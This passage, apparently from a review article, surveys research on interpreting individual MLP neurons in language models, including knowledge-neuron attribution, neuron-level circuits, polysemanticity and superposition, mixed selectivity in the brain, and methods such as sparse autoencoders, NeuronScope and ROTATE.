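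It is also unclear whether other layers or models have such a structure. An automatic search of all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small found no tightly linked neurons, but it also missed the Core, which Balogh already knew was in the last layer. In the two larger GPT-2 models, he tested the neurons with the same index numbers. Those are unrelated neurons with different weights, so the negative result is weak evidence that the larger models lack an equivalent.

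### Knowledge neurons

In 2022, Dai and colleagues used integrated gradients to find what they called knowledge neurons, which seemed responsible for particular facts in BERT. BERT is a language model that predicts a missing word from the text on both sides of it. If a neuron stores the fact that Paris is the capital of France, it should matter when BERT predicts France's capital but not when it predicts the chemical symbol for gold. Removing the neuron should also make BERT less likely to predict "Paris" as the capital.

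Neither prediction held in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh applied the method to 20 factual prompts and took the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each. Eight neurons appeared on at least 16 of the 20 lists, although the facts were unrelated. Zeroing the 20 neurons chosen for a prompt raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average. The probability rose for 17 prompts, barely changed for two and fell for one.

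Balogh's explanation is that attribution finds neurons that influence an answer, which don't necessarily store the fact. Many of the selected neurons push towards common words, so removing them makes the factual answer more likely. On average, 7.3 of the 20 neurons on each list were among his 27 named neurons, compared with 0.18 expected from a random draw. He acknowledges that a random draw is a weak baseline, because attribution selects influential neurons and the named ones were already influential. The same neurons also recur across unrelated facts, which is better evidence.

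The knockout test can also mislead, because zeroing 20 neurons together measures only their combined effect. A few neurons that strongly promote "the" could mask another that helps with the fact. Another test is to copy the neurons' activations from one prompt to another and see whether the answer changes. Balogh tried this with five pairs of countries and none of the answers changed, but five pairs are too few to show much.

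These results weaken the idea that a high attribution score identifies a stored fact, but they don't refute Dai and colleagues' claim about BERT, which Balogh did not test. Facts could also enter the residual stream earlier in GPT-2. Geva and colleagues found in 2023 that MLP layers in the middle of a model promote correct attributes of a subject. Balogh accepts this and argues that the last layer has a different function because the likely answers are already present by then.

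Both of Balogh's papers are single-author preprints. They study a model with 124 million parameters, tested on encyclopedia text, and their detailed findings concern one of its 12 layers. They are most useful for showing that a neuron can have high activity, output size and attribution even when removing it has little effect, or the opposite of the effect expected from its label.

### Finding circuits made of neurons

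Arora and colleagues studied a much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for a circuit, the smallest set of neurons that accounts for one behaviour, rather than trying to explain a layer. Many researchers build circuits from sparse autoencoder (SAE) features because they assume individual neurons are too polysemantic to be useful.

The main task was subject-verb agreement. Each example pairs a sentence opening such as "The parents", which calls for "are", with a version that calls for "is". The measure m is the difference between the logits of the two verbs. Arora and colleagues scored every unit by attribution on 300 such pairs, kept the highest-scoring ones, and replaced all the others with their average activations. They then evaluated the circuit on 40 new pairs with two measures:

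$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit only}) - m_0}{m(\text{full model}) - m_0}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit removed}) - m_0}{m(\text{full model}) - m_0}$$

where m₀ is the value when every unit is at its average. If the full model's logit difference is 4, m₀ is 1, the circuit alone gives 3.7 and the model without the circuit gives 1.3, then faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. Despite its name, completeness should be close to zero, because nothing that does the job should remain outside the circuit.

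The second measure, completeness, helps detect redundant neurons that a circuit leaves out. In the earlier network where either A or B is enough, and with zero as the replacement value, a circuit containing only A has a perfect faithfulness of 1. But removing A leaves B in place, so completeness is also 1, which shows that the circuit is missing a neuron.

Two changes made neurons competitive with SAE features. The first was to use activations inside the MLP layer instead of the entries of the layer's output vector, which earlier comparisons had used. This made circuits about 100 times smaller. A likely reason is that the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a significance that the output coordinates lack.

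The second was a better attribution method, RelP, which needs a single backward pass. For each input, it treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed multipliers. Swish(z), for example, equals z times a factor between 0 and 1, and RelP holds that factor at its current value. It also fixes the attention shares and the normalisation divisor. Gated neurons still multiply two sums together, which would count their contribution twice. If the sums are 2 and 1.5, their product is 3, but multiplying each sum by its gradient and adding the results gives 2 × 1.5 + 1.5 × 2 = 6. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each such multiplication.

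With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, counting a neuron once for each sentence position where it appears in the circuit. The model has 458,752 MLP neurons. Circuits built from SAE features were no smaller. The evaluation used the original model, so RelP's simplifications affected only which neurons it selected. Scoring neurons without the paired sentences gave similar results, as did using MLP activations in two Gemma 2 models.

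The comparison applies only to the autoencoders tested, and better ones might give smaller circuits. The circuits also contain only MLP neurons. Attention remains in place and has to carry information about the subject to the position where the model predicts the verb.

The neurons in the circuit for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have" fit this division of roles. At "secretaries" and "near", the circuit mostly uses middle-layer neurons that respond to whether a noun is singular or plural. At "cars", just before the verb, it uses neurons in the last few layers that relate to the verb's form. One neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages, which makes it a candidate recogniser. Another, in layer 29, responds just before forms of "to be", also in several languages. Its activation is positive before the Dutch *zijn* and negative before the Italian *siano*.

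The researchers worked out these roles by reading the examples that activated each neuron most. Automatic descriptions by Choi and colleagues were also available, but they were often unhelpful. For instance, the description of the layer 17 neuron's positive activations begins "words indicating qualities or categories" and misses the plural pattern. An intervention can show that a neuron matters for agreement, but someone still has to work out what it contributes.

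A second task needed two steps of reasoning, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. For this question, the researchers used attribution to select 257 neurons in the chat version of the model. They hand-picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, sorted them into six groups, and multiplied each group's activations by a constant. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling any group except the one for the general concept of a state could change the model's top answer.

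Surprisingly, scaling the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 was enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. The neuron's label concerns the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Unlike neuron 2123 in GPT-2 Small, it helps control the output that its label describes.

The circuits are still too large to read easily. When Arora and colleagues also selected connections between neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness on the agreement task. In the capitals study, they also had to exclude 12 neurons by hand because these were always active and appeared at many positions in every dataset. That study scored neurons relative to zero, which can cause the same error as zero ablation. A neuron with an activation of 6 on every prompt can score highly without carrying any information about the question, whereas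 it would score zero relative to its own average.

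## Neurons with mixed roles and classifications that disagree

Many neurons do not fit a single label, for several reasons that are easy to confuse. A neuron may respond to several unrelated features, or it may respond to one feature but use it in several ways. Its role may also change with context. Some neurons have no individual role and perform a function only as part of a group. A method that solves one of these problems may not help with the others.

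### Several features in one neuron

Four neurons can store six features if each feature turns on a different pair of neurons:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cars | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Clocks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Boats | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Trees | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bread | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron 1 fires for cats, cars and clocks. If the six features are equally common and never occur together, its recall as a cat detector is 100% but its precision is 33%. A later neuron can still detect cats by computing ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1), which is 1 for cats and 0 for the other five features.

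This is superposition, because there are more features than neurons and the features' directions overlap. For example, the directions for cats and cars have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The scheme fails when certain features appear together. If an image shows a cat next to a loaf of bread, all four neurons are on, and the detectors for cars, clocks, boats and trees all give false alarms.

Ablation would not reveal a "cat neuron" either. Removing neuron 1 makes the later detectors miss cats, cars and clocks, and removing neuron 2 makes them miss cats, boats and trees. A researcher who tested only cats would find both neurons necessary and might label each a cat neuron.

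### Several roles in one neuron

A neuron concerned with a single subject can still have several roles. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in layer 4 of OLMo-7B that activates on *Ireland*. They translated its three weight vectors into tokens in two ways. With the embedding matrix, *Ireland* was among the top tokens for all three vectors, which suggests that the neuron strengthens what it detects. With the unembedding matrix, the gate vector again matched Ireland, but the output vector pointed away from *UK* and *London*.

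The neuron may therefore recognise Ireland, strengthen that signal and add the information that Ireland is not in the United Kingdom. All three describe the same response to one feature, so listing more features would not separate them. The evidence is thin, though. Gerstner and Schütze call most of their analyses of this kind "quick and dirty", and translating vectors into output tokens is unreliable in early layers.

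### A role that changes with context

Neuron 31.9634, in the last layer of OLMo-7B, has output weights that point away from the word *again*. Its gate weights point roughly the same way as its output weights, and its input weights point roughly the opposite way. It therefore belongs to the depletion class, which contains neurons that subtract a direction they detect. But Gerstner and Schütze found that it sometimes makes *again* more likely.

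A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose the first entry of the stream represents *again* and the second represents other information. The neuron has gate weights (−1, 1), input weights (1, 0) and output weights (−1, 0). The cosine between gate and output weights is 0.71, close to the real neuron's 0.72.

| Stream | Gate product | Activation | First entry afterwards | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
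| (1, 2) | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | Weakens *again* |
| (1, 0) | −1 | −0.27 | 1.27 | Strengthens *again* |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | −0.73 | −0.27 | Weakens "not *again*" |

*Again* is equally present in the first two rows, and only the other information determines whether the neuron weakens or strengthens it. As with the closed gates described earlier, the strengthening depends on Swish's small negative values.

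The real neuron seems to do all three. Its strong positive activations are often on punctuation, before words such as *meanwhile* or *instead*, and Gerstner and Schütze think that it may keep the model from predicting the similar word *again*. It has weaker negative activations where *again* is a plausible next word, for example after *once*, and there it reinforces the prediction. Its strongest negative activations have no obvious connection with *again*. They suggest that in those cases the stream may point towards "not *again*" by accident because of superposition, in which the stream represents more concepts than it has dimensions, and that the neuron corrects the error. They did not test any of this by changing the neuron's activation.

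Another neuron in the same model promotes *when* if words about time are likely and *when* is not. If neither is likely, it makes *when* even less likely. In their later work on GLUScope, Gerstner and Schütze point out that a gated neuron's two products can each be positive or negative, and that the four combinations sometimes have quite different functions. A neuron with such different functions needs more than one description, even if it concerns only one word.

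There is some causal evidence that negative values matter. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) set only the negative pre-activations (the totals before the nonlinear function) of a small group of neurons to zero, which noticeably disrupted the model's grammar. The extra errors occurred mostly on words such as determiners and prepositions. Control interventions, including some matched for perplexity, left grammatical performance largely unchanged.

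### A role that only a group has

In the clock example, five neurons together compute the sum of two hours, though no single neuron does. Neurons can also recognise a feature jointly, as with each pair in the table of six features.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, use the term "feature synergy" for cases where a few neurons together give a clearer feature than any of them alone. They looked for such cases in an early layer of a 50-layer image network. They scored each neuron by a measure of the visual similarity between its five most activating images. They then clustered the layer's activations to find directions that combine several neurons, and scored those too. The combined directions scored higher than the individual neurons, even when they were built from only the less interpretable half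 of the neurons.

The score agreed only moderately with human judgements, and only in the earlier layers. It also relied on just the five images that activated each direction most strongly. The results support the idea that groups of neurons can recognise features more cleanly than single neurons do, but they do not show what the network uses those groups for.

### Why mixing can be useful

Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, found that single neurons in the brain's prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and decisions, also respond to mixtures of aspects of a task. They argued that this mixed selectivity is useful because it lets a simple readout (a later neuron that applies a threshold to one weighted sum) distinguish more situations.

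Suppose a task has two yes-or-no variables, such as whether a picture is red and whether it is round. There are four possible situations, and 16 rules for assigning "yes" or "no" to each of them. If each neuron represents one variable, a readout can implement 14 of these rules, all except XOR and its opposite. Adding a neuron that fires only when both variables are "yes" lets the readout implement all 16.

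The advantage grows quickly with the number of variables:

| Variables | Situations | Possible rules | Rules available with one neuron per variable | Neurons needed for every rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 14 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 104 | 7 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 15 |

The mixing has to be nonlinear, for the same reason that a linear neuron cannot be a transforming one. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* also distinguishes linear from nonlinear mixing, and notes that researchers have rarely found purely linear mixing in the brain.

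According to *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, mixed codes can also make information more reliable, even if no later neuron uses a weighted sum. That would make them useful for features that no task requires the brain to combine.

But mixed neurons can also appear when nothing has selected for them. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* reports that 99.9% of 1,000 neurons had mixed selectivity in simulations of a reservoir network, a type of network with random internal connections. Finding mixed neurons in a trained network is therefore weak evidence that training favoured mixing.

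Mixed selectivity is also more common in some brain areas than in others. *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* (Onken, Xie and colleagues, 2019) studied 1,008 neurons in monkeys choosing between juices. The neurons' responses fell into distinct groups, which represented the value of one offer, the value of the chosen juice or which juice the monkey chose. In another part of the prefrontal cortex, *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* found neurons specific to a number or a decision alongside neurons that responded to combinations.

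The share of neurons that count as mixed also depends on the definition. In *Multidimensional Neural Selectivity in the Primate Amygdala*, a neuron counted as mixed if it responded to a combination of a stimulus's category and value but to neither one separately. Only 11 of 308 neurons (3.6%) met this definition. Another 51 responded to the combination and to at least one of the two variables separately. Including them raises the share to 20%.

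In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, two macaques learned an XOR rule that linked colour and shape to a reward. The task requires nonlinear mixing, but the number of dimensions in the neurons' activity fell as the animals learned it. A brain may need only the combination that solves a task rather than every possible one.

The comparison with artificial networks is useful but inexact. *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* notes that neurons of particular anatomical types can specialise in certain aspects of behaviour. Neurons in an MLP layer have no anatomical types and differ only in their weights. Mixed selectivity also describes what a neuron responds to, so a neuron that responds to several features might still have only one effect on later layers.

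### Two classifications of the same neurons

Even if researchers agreed on how to describe mixtures, they might still sort neurons differently. Gerstner and Schütze compared two schemes on all 352,256 MLP neurons in OLMo-7B. One was their own set of six input-output classes. The other was the set of roles that Gurnee and colleagues had defined by a neuron's effect on the output. The table combines typical and atypical members of each class:

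| Input-output class | Prediction | Suppression | Partition | Entropy or attention | No output role | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | 21 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 238 | 260 |
| Conditional enrichment | 62 | 0 | 179 | 0 | 122,106 | 122,347 |
| Depletion | 187 | 0 | 112 | 2 | 546 | 847 |
| Conditional depletion | 87 | 1 | 37 | 2 | 12,356 | 12,483 |
| Proportional change | 136 | 206 | 155 | 2 | 23,443 | 23,942 |
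| Orthogonal output | 826 | 203 | 516 | 0 | 190,832 | 192,377 |
| Total | 1,319 | 410 | 1,000 | 6 | 349,521 | 352,256 |

The output-based roles cover only 2,735 neurons, or 0.8%, whereas the input-output classes cover all of them. Gerstner and Schütze present this as an advantage of their scheme, but the difference in coverage overstates the advantage. Their scheme labels every neuron because any neuron that does not write along a direction it reads goes into the orthogonal output class. That class contains 55% of the neurons, and knowing that a neuron is in it tells us little about what the neuron does.

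The number of neurons without an output role also depends partly on the researchers' choices. Gerstner and Schütze counted exactly 1,000 partition neurons, then set a very high threshold for prediction and suppression neurons so that the groups would not overlap. A lower threshold would have labelled more neurons.

Some categories in the two schemes are related. About 36% of depletion neurons have an output role, compared with 0.2% of conditional enrichment neurons. This difference may just be because depletion neurons, like prediction and suppression neurons, are concentrated in the last layers.

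The absence of suppression neurons from the depletion class is somewhat doubtful. A gated neuron can add or subtract its output vector, so Gerstner and Schütze had to guess which it usually does from the cosine between its two reading vectors, and they warned that this guess was not very trustworthy. This rule classifies neuron 31.9634 as a prediction neuron for *again*, but the neuron often has positive activations, which make *again* less likely.

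### How much the threshold matters

The boundaries between the input-output classes are another source of disagreement, because Gerstner and Schütze's plots did not show six separate clusters. In the middle layers, most neurons formed one large cloud between the orthogonal output and conditional enrichment classes, and in many models arms extended from it towards other classes. A separate cluster near the depletion class appeared only in the last few layers.

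A threshold of 0.5 cuts through these clouds. The effect is easy to see in the six OLMo-7B neurons that Gerstner and Schütze chose as examples of their classes. Applying their rules to the published cosines with slightly different thresholds gives these labels:

| Word the neuron concerns | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *review* | Enrichment | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
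| *well* | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment | Orthogonal output |
| *again* | Depletion | Depletion | Depletion |
| *these* | Depletion | Conditional depletion | Orthogonal output |
| *when* | Depletion | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |
| *there* | Proportional change | Orthogonal output | Orthogonal output |

Only the *again* neuron keeps the same label throughout, and it is also the only one whose behaviour varies with context. The *these* neuron has a cosine of −0.4992 between its gate and output weights, so it misses the depletion class by less than 0.001. For individual neurons, the three cosines are more informative than the class. The trend across layers is more reliable because the median cosine shows it without any threshold.

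Onken and colleagues offer a better way to test whether categories are real. They first grouped brain neurons by the similarity of their responses, without using labels. They then grouped the same neurons by the variables they might represent and measured how well the two groupings agreed. In their tests on artificial data, a simpler check failed when two labels were placed at opposite ends of one long, continuous cluster, because the statistics showed a gap as if there were two separate groups. A researcher could use the same approach on neurons' cosines by first looking for clusters and then comparing them with the six classes.

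Differences between models are harder to attribute to thresholds. For example, depletion neurons come early in GPT-2 but late in gated models. Gerstner and Schütze also cite Voita and colleagues, who found that some early neurons in OPT, a family of models with plain ReLU neurons, detect a token and then suppress it. Voita and colleagues classified neurons by their activations, so these may not be depletion neurons in the same sense. Gerstner and Schütze plausibly attribute this difference in position to gating, but the models also differ in size, training data and other parts of their design. A clean test would train two models that differ only in whether their neurons have gates.

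A researcher's choice of categories can also cause problems. Hirlimann, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a language model that handle particular relations between things. They found no strong set of parts for the relation between products and companies, but ablation had a much clearer effect when they narrowed the relation to cars and their manufacturers. The broader category apparently mixed several relations that the model handles differently.

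### What counts as a feature

Labels such as "recognising" and "polysemantic" also depend on what counts as a feature, and researchers use the word in several ways. Some mean a variable in the algorithm the network carries out. In practice, many mean any noticeable property of the input that they can find in the activations and change there with predictable results. Theoretical work often takes the features as given, as in the toy networks that received five features as inputs. Klindt and colleagues use a practical definition based on what people can discern.

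These definitions can give different answers for the same network. Suppose a network represents each of four verb forms with two numbers. The first is 1 for plural and −1 for singular, and the second is 1 for past and −1 for present. Then *were* is (1, 1), *are* is (1, −1), *was* is (−1, 1) and *is* is (−1, −1).

A sparse autoencoder with four dictionary entries could represent these verbs in two ways. It could have one entry each for plural, singular, past and present, and rebuild *were* from "plural" and "past" at a strength of 1 each. Or it could have one entry for each combination, such as "plural past", and rebuild *were* from that entry alone at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct all four verbs exactly, but training favours the combinations because it penalises the total strength of the entries used, which for each verb is 2 with the first dictionary and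 about 1.41 with the second.

A neuron that fires for *were* and *are* recognises one feature, plural, under the first dictionary, but responds to two features and looks polysemantic under the second. A neuron that fires only for *were* combines two features under the first dictionary and recognises a single feature under the second. The neurons are the same in both cases, so measuring them more accurately would not settle which labels are right.

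How later layers use the information can help researchers decide what to treat as a feature. If those layers use number to choose a pronoun and ignore tense, treating "plural" as a feature gives a simpler account of the computation. The combinations of number and tense may still be useful to someone who wants to check the network's behaviour case by case. Researchers can confidently identify an algorithm's variables mainly in small networks trained on simple mathematical tasks, and even for modular addition they later revised their account of what the neurons compute.

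### Explaining each meaning separately

One way to handle polysemantic neurons is to write several descriptions of each. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a series of language-model agents. The first reads the text that activates a neuron most and writes a broad explanation. The next splits that explanation into single conditions, and another groups similar conditions. A final agent rewrites the explanation for each group over about five rounds, using the correlation between predicted and actual activations as feedback.

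In four layers of each of three language models, the method found an average of 2.2 to 5.5 meanings per neuron. Rewriting raised the scores by 0.05 to 0.10, and the final scores were between 0.39 and 0.66. The main comparison was with the same method without the rewriting step, so it shows that feedback helps but doesn't show that separate descriptions are better than a single one.

The number of meanings is also uncertain, because the method groups pieces of a written explanation by their similarity. It found about twice as many meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B as in Gemma-2-2B. The Llama neurons may be more mixed, or the first agent may have written longer lists for them. Like other methods that start from the strongest activations, this one can also miss meanings that activate a neuron more weakly.

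NeuronScope addresses mixed features but not mixed roles, since it never examines what a neuron writes. This is a serious gap because a neuron has only one output vector. If a neuron fires for both French text and Python code, it adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream in both cases, although a gated neuron may reverse the sign. Describing the two inputs separately would not show what that output does in each context.

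### Splitting a neuron's weights

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, split the weight vectors themselves. Their method, ROTATE, looks for directions close to a neuron's weight vector that concern a small set of tokens. It starts from the weight vector w, rotates it to get a new vector v, and minimises

$$L = -\lambda \log\big(1 + \mathrm{Kurt}(z)\big) + 1 - \cos(w, v)$$

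Here z contains the effect of v on every token's score, and λ sets the balance between giving z a high kurtosis and keeping v close to the original vector. The method finds one direction, which Avrahamy and colleagues call a vocabulary channel, then masks the tokens most responsible for it and searches again. They ran 50 rounds for each vector.

High kurtosis is a reasonable sign that a direction concerns a single concept. In two language models, earlier researchers had identified neurons that each promote one concept, and the typical neuron of this kind had higher kurtosis than at least 90% of random neurons from the same layers.

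Avrahamy and colleagues tested a channel by removing it from the neuron's weights. Suppose a neuron has gate weights (0.8, 0.6), with a channel for years along (1, 0) and one for colours along (0, 1). Removing the year channel leaves (0, 0.6). The gate product then falls from 1.6 to 0 for a stream of (2, 0), which represents a year, but stays at 1.2 for a stream of (0, 2), which represents a colour.

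Real neurons behaved much like this. Removing the channel that best matched an input drove the activation towards zero, while removing another channel hardly changed it. This result is partly expected from the choice of channel, because the one that best matches an input tends to account for most of the gate product. But the activation would not have fallen so far if many channels had contributed equally.

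Avrahamy and colleagues also asked a language model to write new examples from each channel's description and tested whether they activated the neuron more than unrelated text did. Between 46% and 71% of channels passed, depending on the model and layer, compared with 17% to 25% of random channels. SAE features chosen to match the same weights passed 33% to 49% of the time. The SAEs were trained on the residual stream rather than on neurons' weights, so the comparison does not show that SAE features are worse in general.

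The method was particularly good at describing moderate activations. A language model compared descriptions built from the channels with those that Choi and colleagues had based on the strongest activations. For text ranked 100th to 500th by activation, the model chose the channel descriptions 63% to 69% of the time.

ROTATE therefore makes real progress on mixed features, at least those that correspond to a set of tokens. It could easily miss a feature such as "near the end of a paragraph", which has no characteristic vocabulary. It also helps a little with mixed roles, because it can split the reading and output vectors separately, which lets a researcher compare the two lists of channels. But it cannot pair each input channel with an output channel because, as Avrahamy and colleagues note, a neuron writes all of its output channels whenever it fires.

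### Replacing neurons with SAE features

Sparse autoencoders avoid this restriction by describing combinations of neurons. In the example with six features, an autoencoder could learn a separate entry for each pair, so "cats" no longer shares a unit with "cars" and "clocks". Each entry would also have its own output direction, the sum of what its two neurons write, so features that share a neuron can still have different effects. If neuron 1 writes (1, 1), neuron 2 writes (1, −1) and neuron 3 writes (−1, 1), then cats, which use neurons 1 and 2, add (2, 0) to the stream, and cars, which use neurons 1 and 3, add (0, 2).

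This can resolve mixed features and some of the mixed roles that result from them. But roles can still change with context, and a single feature can still have several roles, like the one that recognised "contact" and promoted "lenses". As in the *were* example, an autoencoder may also learn combinations of properties instead of the individual properties that later layers use separately.

Circuit analysis may not require replacing neurons with SAE features, since Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from neurons could be just as small. But a small circuit can still contain polysemantic neurons. If a task involves cats but never cars or clocks, neuron 1 will behave like a cat neuron throughout the test, and that label will be wrong once the inputs include cars.
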